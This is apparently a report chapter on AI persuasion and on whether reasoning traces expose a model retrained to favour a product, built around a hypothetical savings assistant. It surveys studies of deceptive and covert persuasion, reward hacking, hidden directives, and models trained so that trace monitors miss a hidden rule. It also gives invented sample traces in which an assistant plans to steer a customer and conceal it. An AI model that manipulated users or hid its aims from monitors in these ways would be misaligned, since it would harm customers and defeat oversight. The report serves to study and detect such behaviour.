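*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems on the same persuasion task, using ten policy questions. Ordinary crowd workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared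 with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The same researchers also tested whether the advantage extends to actions. In an experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. The study used closed models prompted to argue from information, so it shows what strong models can do when asked to persuade, but it doesn't test retraining.

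People varied widely around these averages. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, a reasoning model, tried to persuade participants, who reported their opinion after each of its messages. About half barely changed their opinion, while the others moved a lot in the first few messages and then drifted partly back. The groups were small (44 and 40 people), but if savers behave similarly, a slanted assistant would have little effect on many of them and a large effect on others.

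### Changing the weights and choosing the replies

The 2025 study also tried to make models more persuasive by changing their weights. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. This added only 0.26 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

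The method that worked used a reward model to choose replies, without changing the talking model's weights. The researchers trained this separate model to read a conversation and predict how much a possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the talking model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

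A simplified calculation shows where such a gain comes from. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve. Picking the highest-scoring of k replies then gains, on average,

gain = ρ × σ × m(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasiveness, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and their true persuasiveness, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. m(k) is about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20, so adding more replies soon stops helping much. If the replies are all alike, σ is small and choosing among them makes little difference.

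Selection did less for closed models, adding 0.63 points on average and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models produce more consistent replies after their developers' extensive training, which may explain the smaller gain.

A host or deployer controls what the user sees, so either can manipulate users by selecting among a model's replies, whether the model is open or closed. Someone who only uploads a modified model file can't do this, because the selection happens outside the file. For the same reason, inspecting the downloaded weights would not reveal the selection.

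In the study, fine-tuning the small open model on persuasive conversations had no measurable effect on its persuasiveness. The model improved because of a fine-tuned reward model, which was a closed model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's API. Public accounts of the study have blurred this distinction. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

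Changing a model's weights may still make it more persuasive. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o seem to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's later training, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg's team estimates that this is slightly more than a model would gain from 100 times as much computing power in its original training. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. The team itself tried only one kind of weight change, training on examples, and did not test reinforcement learning.

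Someone who modifies a model may not need to make it more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B moved opinions by about 6 points without any persuasion training when a prompt told it which side to take. The altered weights only have to make the model favour Alder, because it can already argue persuasively.

### More claims, less accuracy

The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information. Hackenburg's team tried eight prompts for persuasion in the 2025 study. The best one, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

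The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the effect well, with each extra claim associated with another 0.3 points. This is only a correlation, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their 2026 study of expert persuaders. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then limited an AI to messages of about 51 words at a human pace, and coached the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted one only tied with them. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

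More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Another language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims from the 2025 conversations as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence and 78% under the other prompts. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while the fine-tuning that failed to make them more persuasive raised it by 4.9 points.

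The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no visible extra effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

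This is bad news for anyone who hopes that fact-checking would catch a slanted savings assistant, which could push Alder with true statements alone.

However, people may not stay for a long argument outside an experiment. The participants in the 2025 study were paid crowd workers, and Hackenburg's team thinks the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice may be how little appetite people have for demanding political discussions. That limit is probably weaker for advice than for politics, since someone who opens a savings app with a question wants an answer and expects it to include facts.

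### Trying to persuade and succeeding

Someone could also make a model pushier by accident. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that doesn't write reasoning traces. They trained it on about a thousand arguments for harmless claims, after removing every argument that used deception. They then tested it with a simulated user who doubted some claim, without instructing it to persuade anyone.

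The share of first replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% on harmless opinions, such as whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled, and from 25% to 33% on claims that would weaken human control over AI. It rose from zero to 4% on plainly harmful claims and hardly changed on controversial topics.

Activation steering did much less. The researchers steered the original model toward an "evil", sycophantic or hallucinating character, and also along a direction they had built from examples of persuasion. The characters appeared in the model's answers, but it tried to persuade only slightly more often on some topics and slightly less often on others. Fine-tuning on villainous answers raised the rate of attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories to 70%, and cut the rate for true, harmless facts from 91% to 6%.

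The result of the harmless training may reflect a habit more than a new goal. All the training examples were one-sided arguments, so the model may have learned to take a side whenever it saw a claim, whereas the original model usually gave a balanced reply. Training on sales conversations could teach a similar habit, which might then show up in conversations unrelated to sales.

*Emergent Persuasion* measures only how often a model tries to persuade. The model wasn't talking to people, so the results can't show whether its attempts would have changed anyone's mind. The 2025 study of political opinions did measure success, and found that fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on it. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that fine-tuning can easily change how often a model tries to persuade, but less easily how well it succeeds.

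That is enough to cause harm, because models already persuade well when used for that purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

### Does reasoning make a model more persuasive?

A reasoning model could in theory use its trace to work out what a person knows and wants, and then plan what to tell them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 can do this. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand others through their beliefs and desires.)

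The researchers used a game about three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, the target knows only some, and the persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal. If the persuader reveals everything, a rational target will choose a different one, but the persuader can win by revealing certain facts and withholding others. In half of the games, the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to find out by asking.

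The first target was a program that changed its choice only when the revealed facts served its assigned values. In the next experiment, people played the target, again with assigned values. In the last, people judged the proposals by their own values. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | o3, shown the target's mind | People, shown the target's mind | o3, not shown | People, not shown |
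|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 almost always failed when it had to discover the target's beliefs, doing no better than chance. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, though its small lead in the games where the target's beliefs weren't provided could have been luck. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Moore's team also had to drop more than half of the games in the last experiment because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers.

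o3 didn't win by probing the other person's mind. In the last experiment, when it had to find out what the target knew and valued, it revealed about five facts per game and asked fewer than one question on average, while human persuaders revealed about half as many facts and asked about twice as many questions. Moore and colleagues describe this as flooding the conversation with information, which fits what the political experiments found about the number of claims.

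In a savings app, the customer has already entered her details, so the model wouldn't need to be good at getting her to reveal them. It would be in much the same position as o3 in the games where it knew the target's situation, which were the games o3 won most clearly.

None of this shows that the reasoning itself helped persuade people. Moore's team compared o3 with people, not with a version of o3 that answered without reasoning. GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models in the 2025 political experiments, so a model can persuade without a reasoning trace. A direct test would randomly assign people to talk to a model such as Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on or off. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that reasoning models persuade about as well as other strong models than to assume they persuade better.

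### Do people notice?

In the experiment closest to the savings example, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, two of which (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) have open weights.

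Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. A participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
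| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A person who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. People chose sponsored books at three times that rate when the chatbot pushed them freely, and at twice that rate when it hid its aim. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so there was no sign that the open-weight models were less persuasive than the closed ones.

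Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, unrestricted persuasion added 34 percentage points and hidden persuasion added 14, or about 40% as much. Someone who modifies a model and wants to stay hidden would probably see a similar reduction. Even so, the chatbot that hid its aim won over about 14 extra people in every 100, compared with 4 in the earlier savings example.

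Only 14.6% of participants said they had sensed any steering when the chatbot hid its aim, compared with 22.3% when it pushed products freely. An estimated 10% of those who used the neutral chatbot, which made no effort to persuade, also suspected steering. This estimate comes from dividing the detection scores by how accurately suspicious participants named the products. The chatbot that hid its aim therefore aroused only slightly more suspicion than the neutral one. Of the products that suspicious participants named, 68% really were sponsored.

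The advance warning and the labels doubled the detection score, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and they could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after the reveal, and most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did.

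Participants were only choosing a free e-book, though, and only about a third of them preferred their book to a dollar, so they had little reason to examine the advice. People might be more careful with their savings, but they might also depend more on the adviser, because most people can tell whether a novel appeals to them but can't easily judge a fund. The chatbots also got their instructions from a prompt, which can name different products for every customer. A bias trained into the weights is less flexible, and the experiment didn't test one.

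In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice, including advice about money. Their 1,035 participants each chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. For some participants, the prompt gave the model a hidden aim that served its owner, such as making people more favourable to investing more money, even in risky products. For others, the hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, or the model had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

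Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, counting movement in either direction. The median change was close to zero, so the average doesn't show that the model pulled people 16 points its way. The researchers also scored the conversations on nine automated ratings of manipulation, ethics or persuasiveness. Only one correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was just 0.14.

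A conversation can evidently look manipulative without changing anyone's mind, or change someone's mind while looking harmless. Noise may partly explain why the ratings are only weakly related to belief change, since people don't put a slider in exactly the same place twice. But when the researchers asked language models to predict the change in belief directly, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.46, so the transcripts contained relevant information that the ratings missed.

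Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and others on financial and emotional decisions. People who talked to a model with a hidden manipulative aim shifted toward harmful options, and adding explicit psychological tactics made the model only slightly more effective. This again suggests that someone modifying a model may only need to give it a goal.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

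Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They used AI accounts without telling users that the accounts were automated or getting their consent to the experiment. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

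For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a language model chose one, much as the reward model did in the political experiments. One version personalised its arguments using the user's age, gender, location and politics, which other models had guessed from past posts. Another used a GPT-4o model that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma.

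Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and each account received between 6 and 12 deltas, according to public reports. The users who awarded them believed they were arguing with a person. The released comments aren't labelled by version, so nobody can use them to check whether the fine-tuned model was more persuasive than the others.

The Zurich experiment is weaker evidence that people can't tell than it is often taken to be. The accounts operated for about four months without anyone stopping the experiment. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the public on 26 April. Some users may have doubted a comment and moved on. The archive contains what the accounts wrote, so it can't show how many readers were suspicious.

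The concealment here was also of a different kind. Users of a forum devoted to changing minds know that replies are meant to persuade them, but these users didn't know that a machine had written the replies. A customer of the savings assistant knows that she is talking to a machine, but not that it has been modified to influence her.

### Does visible reasoning make a misleading answer more convincing?

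Some products display the reasoning trace, which could help or harm the user. A saver who reads it might notice that the model wrote six sentences about Alder's returns and half a sentence about its fee. She might also conclude that the model had reasoned carefully, and trust a bad recommendation more.

There is little evidence on this, and the most relevant experiment tested explanations, not reasoning traces. Danry and others, whom Shen and colleagues cite, compared honest and deceptive explanations by language models in 2025. According to the paper's title, the deceptive ones changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often. An explanation is part of the answer and openly addresses the reader, while a trace looks like private working. That might make a trace more convincing, if people tend to believe what they think they have overheard, but this is a guess.

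Other results also suggest that a visible trace wouldn't protect people much. The trace adds claims to the conversation, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Salvi's participants often chose sponsored books even when they could see the label, so giving people relevant information doesn't ensure that they use it. Readers also need some knowledge of the subject to find the fault in an argument. The false traces about sleeping pills in *Thought Crime* would have reassured anyone who didn't already know the right dose.

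### The experiment that is missing

None of the experiments here combines a reasoning model, changed weights, a hidden aim and human subjects. The case for concern would be much stronger if one did. The bookshop chatbots had a hidden aim and real customers, but the aim was in the prompt. The fine-tuned GPT-4o on Reddit had changed weights and argued with people who didn't know what it was, but it isn't a reasoning model. o3 is a reasoning model and persuaded people, but it was unmodified. *Thought Crime* altered a reasoning model, which then gave deceptive answers, but didn't measure whether those answers persuaded anyone.

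It is unclear whether the combination would be more or less effective than its parts. Fine-tuning is less precise than a prompt, so a bias trained into the weights might be weaker or might appear in the wrong conversations. It might also be harder to notice, because a chatbot with sales instructions tends to sound like a salesman, while a model that has learned to overrate a product could recommend it in the same tone it uses for everything else.

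The bookshop would be a suitable place to test this, because the stakes are low and the researchers can explain everything to shoppers afterwards. The Zurich team hadn't done this for the people it argued with when Reddit's chief lawyer called its work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Researchers could give shoppers one of three versions of an open-weight reasoning model: unaltered, prompted to favour certain books, or retrained to favour them. Half of the shoppers in each group would see the reasoning trace. The results would show how much influence remains when the bias is trained into the weights instead of written in the prompt, and whether people who read the trace notice the bias more often or trust the recommendations more.

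## Would the visible reasoning reveal the manipulation?

The visible reasoning would sometimes reveal the manipulation. It often shows an aim that the model has to plan for or has just read in its instructions. It is much less reliable when the model simply favours one answer, as a retrained savings assistant would favour the Alder Fund. Most of the evidence comes from unmodified models that researchers influenced through a prompt, though in a few experiments the behaviour came from training.

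### Why a hidden aim might show up

A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. A step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, which limits how many steps the model can chain together internally. The model can extend the chain by writing down an intermediate result, then reading it and continuing from there. To carry out a long scheme, such as working out what a saver fears and building an argument around it, the model may therefore have to write intermediate steps in its reasoning trace.

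Models also tend to write down plans when they don't need to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programming model that writes that a task seems hard, so it will try to skip some of the tests. Cheating follows more naturally from that sentence than honest work does. If cheating earns a reward, training will reinforce reasoning traces that state the plan to cheat.

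Someone modifying a model can more easily train it to stop writing down its reasoning if it does so out of habit than if it needs to. But models need to write down less than researchers thought. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, trained two small open-weight models to solve puzzles 15 and 18 steps long without writing down any of the steps. Ordinary fine-tuning had worked only for puzzles of two or three steps.

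A slight bias toward Alder would be well within both limits. Slightly favoring one fund takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it.

### Why it might not

When a chain of thought is faithful, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as P → C → A, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. An unfaithful model has a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the chain of thought.

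One test is whether the prompt still helps to predict the answer once the trace is known. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C), where P is the prompt, A the answer and C the trace, should be close to zero, which means that the trace contains everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. But the rationalising copy of the savings assistant would also pass this test, so evaluators also need to check whether editing the trace changes the answer.

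Models often seem to settle on an answer before or after it appears in their traces. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open-weight models internally committed to an answer and compared that with when the answer appeared in the trace. The most common mismatch was that the model kept reasoning after it had committed. The estimates are approximate, and the largest model had only 32 billion weights.

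A trace can also be faithful and still mislead its reader. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to give models preferences that conflicted with rules in their prompts. The models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the rules. After reading the traces, some smaller monitors accepted rule-breaking answers that they would have flagged without the traces.

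### How often traces mention what changed the answer

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint toward a wrong answer, and collect the cases in which the model switched to that answer. A faithful trace should then mention the hint:

faithfulness = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

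*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the best-known results, from a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others. When a hint in the prompt influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Among the cases a judge could assess, the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning trace 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with gpt-oss-120b near the top at 84.9%.

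These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because his hints were more explicit.

Acknowledgement rates varied with the type of hint. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited an expert's opinion. When the hint was that the model had given the same answer before, the rate fell to 35.5% overall and 16.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Models seem more likely to mention something that looks like breaking a rule than something that, like a preference for Alder, only makes an answer more appealing.

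Users who see only the answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of traces and 0% of answers did.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested a situation closer to the savings example. Seven reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, were given an irrelevant detail that could shift their choices, such as a remark that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In some cases the user mentioned the detail in passing, and in others the prompt told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor then read the reasoning traces from cases where the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

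| Task | Monitor noticed the influence: instructed and told to hide it | Monitor noticed the influence: no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants and patients, among others | 68% | 57% |
| Hard exam questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a code library | 94% | 93% |

Telling models to hide the influence often made it easier to spot, because they tended to repeat the instruction in their traces. Without an instruction, models could change their choice because of the detail but attribute the choice to price or convenience.

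The researchers told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, which made its task easier than it would be in a real product. (For the three Claude models, it read only summaries of the traces because the API doesn't return the full text.) Even so, it missed most of the influence on everyday choices. Adding an instruction that an honest developer might use to keep a model on topic lowered detection of that influence from 16% to 5% but barely weakened the influence itself.

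Detection rose from 12% to 51% on a comparable set of everyday choices when the models had to connect several facts to see why a detail mattered. Chains of six facts were enough to force most of the models to reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus needed 15. Stronger models may therefore be able to keep more of their reasoning out of the trace.

### What a monitor gains from reading traces

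The best-known evidence in favour of reading traces comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported monitoring one of its most advanced reasoning models while it trained on programming tasks. The model earned its reward by passing tests, and it had learned to cheat by ending the program before all the tests had run or by skipping tests.

A GPT-4o monitor that saw the model's actions and final outputs caught 60% of this cheating. A second GPT-4o monitor that also saw the traces caught 95%. The traces helped most with the first trick, where detection rose from 40% to 93%. About 77% of the second monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 81% of the first monitor's. These figures are rough because the researchers checked the alarms only against the two known tricks, so some apparent false alarms may have been other kinds of cheating.

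This model had learned to cheat in training without being told to, so the experiment shows that behaviour stored in the weights can appear in the trace. That seems to clash with the figure of under 2% in Yanda Chen's paper, where models had also learned to exploit a loophole. The results probably differ because cheating on a programming task takes some working out, while following a hint in a multiple-choice question, which is more like choosing Alder, takes almost none.

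Baker and colleagues could also confirm the cheating with a simple text search. That check wouldn't work for financial advice, because recommending Alder may be reasonable for some customers.

### OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss

Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against a monitor of its traces can teach it to conceal its intentions while still misbehaving. Partly for that reason, OpenAI did not directly optimise the traces of its gpt-oss models, for example by penalising "bad thoughts". OpenAI hoped this would let developers monitor the traces and researchers study how well monitoring works.

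The unrestricted traces can contain invented facts and language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, so the company advises developers to filter or summarise them before showing them to users.

OpenAI's choice doesn't bind people who modify the released model. They can train its traces directly, or make them less revealing by accident. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b without any examples of evading monitors lowered a measure of how much its traces revealed from 0.94 to 0.68. The measure multiplies the share of hidden side tasks that a monitor catches by the share of innocent traces that it doesn't flag. A monitor that is right 97% of the time on both counts scores about 0.94, and one that is right 82% of the time scores about 0.67.

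An honest deployer can make hidden objectives somewhat easier to detect by prompting the model to state them in its reasoning. When Yong and colleagues did this with the altered models, the reasoning traces generally became more revealing. Even without this prompt, hidden tasks that needed written reasoning had remained easier to detect than simple ones.

Developers can try to train models to reason more honestly from the start. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, taught models to check their own reasoning for deception before answering, which reduced deceptive behaviour on their benchmark by 43.8%. But this kind of safeguard is also stored in the weights, so later training could weaken it.

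### Hidden directives in eight open-weight models

The most relevant study of open-weight reasoning models is *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives*, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026. They tested eight models on 100 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same user question, but the system prompt (the standing instructions that users don't see) contained a harmful directive in one and a harmless directive in the other.

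In one pair of prompts, the user asked for three long-term investment strategies. The harmful prompt steered the model toward putting everything into a few shares, and the harmless one toward low-cost retirement funds. Other harmless directives included using metric units or formal British English. Every prompt gave the model an expert role, included an example of reasoning toward the desired conclusion, and banned phrases such as "based on my instructions". The researchers ran each version four times.

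The first check was for direct references in the traces to the instructions or the ban. Qwen3-14B made such a reference in 43.4% of traces with harmful directives and 29.5% with harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 did so in almost every trace with either kind of directive. GLM-5.1 rarely did, and its rate was no higher for harmful directives.

A keyword search misses directives that a trace reveals in other words, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the traces without seeing the system prompt or the answer. It rated how suspicious each trace was from 0 to 100 and guessed the directive. Among traces without telltale keywords, it flagged 94.7% of those with harmful directives and 64.7% of those with harmless ones. It named the harmful target, such as a particular product or claim, in 82.1% of the harmful cases.

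On matched items, the monitor identified the target 80.6% of the time from the trace and 58.2% of the time from the answer alone. The trace clearly added information, but someone who read only the recommendation could often tell what the model was promoting.

Shi and colleagues then ran the same tasks with no directive, which produced 1,520 control traces. The monitor flagged 5.0% of these for Qwen3-14B and 87.5% for Kimi K2.6, with the other models in between. Its guesses were more reliable than its flags, because they matched the target the researchers would have planted in only 6.7% of all control traces, or 11.7% of those where it made a guess. When the researchers compared the guesses for harmful directives with directives from other tasks, none matched.

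False alarms matter a lot if hidden directives are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves a harmful directive. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor flagged 94% of the harmful traces overall and 5% of the clean ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 94 of the 100 harmful traces and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about one alarm in six would be real. For Kimi K2.6, it flagged 99% of the harmful traces and 87.5% of the clean ones, so about one alarm in 90 would be real.

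A deployer can compare results across many traces, though, instead of judging each one alone. If a downloaded copy of Qwen3-14B set off the monitor in 90% of conversations and the original did so in 5%, the deployer would have good reason to investigate the copy. The deployer would have to give both models the same prompt, because harmless instructions, which most commercial assistants have, also set off the monitor.

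The harmful directives may have been conspicuous because they contradicted the model's expert role. In a follow-up on two models, Shi and colleagues separately varied how harmful the directives were and how well they fitted the role. Fit explained the monitor's suspicion and harm alone did not, although the harmful directives that fitted the role were also milder. An adviser that recommends a slightly expensive fund is still acting in character, so a preference for Alder might attract less suspicion.

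The researchers also used activation steering to push MiniMax-M2.5 away from or toward concealment. Keyword disclosures fell from 43.8% with the strongest steering away from concealment to 21.9% with the strongest steering toward it. The monitor still flagged almost the same share of traces, because steering removed the obvious phrases but left the evidence the monitor used.

### When the aim is in the weights

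Shi and colleagues put all their directives in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model instructed this way may paraphrase its instructions, follow their structure or comment on the ban. If a preference is instead trained into the model, there is no wording to repeat. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the monitor would also succeed against trained concealment.

Ashuach and colleagues have since shown that visible reasoning may not reveal the manipulation. They trained a nine-billion-parameter open model to decide loan applications by a hidden rule, and a strong monitor flagged 1.6% of its outputs, compared with 1.2% for a clean control model. When they instead put the rule in the untrained model's prompt, the same monitor flagged every output in which the model reasoned, even when the prompt also told the model to hide the rule.

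The trained model's reasoning looked normal. In 98.4% of cases, it justified the decision by the applicant's finances, which the researchers had made borderline so that either decision would be reasonable. When they changed a single detail so that the hidden rule required the opposite decision, the reasoning almost always supported that decision instead, based on the same finances. A savings assistant could justify recommending either of two similar funds just as easily.

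This experiment shows what deliberate training can achieve, not what usually happens. Someone who modifies a model carelessly might get one whose reasoning reveals more, as in *Thought Crime*, where some traces contained open plans to trick the user. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also ran an early test on models that had learned to cheat at coding in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. For the Olmo model, their monitor detected less as training went on. Nobody has measured how often an ordinary commercial preference shows up in the trace after fine-tuning.

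### Three traces from the savings assistant

Suppose a customer is 30 years from retirement and the assistant compares Alder, which charges 1% a year, with the Birch index fund (also invented), which charges 0.2%. Each of these invented traces ends by recommending Alder.

The first is an open plan:

> She wants a fund for the next 30 years. I need to get her to choose Alder. Birch is much cheaper, so I'll start with Alder's returns and keep the part about fees short. I shouldn't let her see that I had already decided.

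This trace would let a monitor infer the target, the method and the intention to conceal it. The monitor couldn't tell whether the aim came from the weights or from the deployer's prompt, but an honest deployer could check the prompt. Real traces can be just as explicit. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one in which the model acknowledged hiding information, planned a cover story and expressed satisfaction at the deception.

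The second is a rationalisation:

> Alder is the right fund for her. It costs more than Birch, but new investors often panic and sell when the market falls. An experienced manager will give her the confidence to stay invested, which is worth far more than 0.8% a year.

This trace starts with its conclusion and makes every consideration support it. Shi and colleagues gave their monitor a list of warning signs that included treating a conclusion as fixed and working backwards from a named product. A careful reader would also notice that nothing supports the claim about confidence. But an unaltered model can make a weak argument too, so a monitor could reasonably flag this as bad advice without being able to determine that anyone had planted it. A weaker monitor might accept the argument, as the small monitors did in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models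 Won't Say So* includes a real trace like this one, in which the model described its concealment as offering "a different perspective".

The third is an ordinary comparison with a skewed choice of facts:

> With 30 years to go, long-term growth matters most. Over the past five years, Alder returned 9.1% a year and Birch returned 8.4%. Alder holds shares in 14 countries, and its manager has been there since 2011. Birch follows a broad index. Both would suit her, but I'd suggest Alder because it has the stronger record.

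Every statement here could be true, and the conclusion follows from the facts the model included. Shi and colleagues told their monitor to treat this pattern as a sign of ordinary reasoning. But the trace doesn't mention fees, and five years may be the period that makes Alder look best. A monitor that saw only the trace would probably pass it. One that also had the fund documents could point out the missing fee, but a single omission is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because honest advisers and unaltered models also leave things out.

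Comparing the traces from two cases can reveal more than reading either alone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a case where adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed a model's decision on a loan. In one trace, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem. In the other, it said that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It didn't cite religion as a reason in either. The equivalent test in the savings app would be to swap the names of the two funds and leave their figures alone. If the assistant then praised Birch's returns and ignored its 1% fee, it would be making a consistent mistake about fees. If it instead objected to the fee and still chose Alder, the name would be determining the recommendation.

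## What would it take to detect a modified model?

A company that downloads a model may want to know whether it has the file the developer published, whether the model behaves differently from the original, and whether the model has a hidden aim. The company can check the file with a quick calculation. Comparing behaviour takes thousands of test questions and sometimes thousands of people. Nobody has a reliable test for a hidden aim. The best evidence on detecting one comes from audits of models that researchers had trained to conceal an aim, but those models didn't write reasoning traces, and their aim produced odder behaviour than a slight preference for one fund.

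### Is this the file the developer published?

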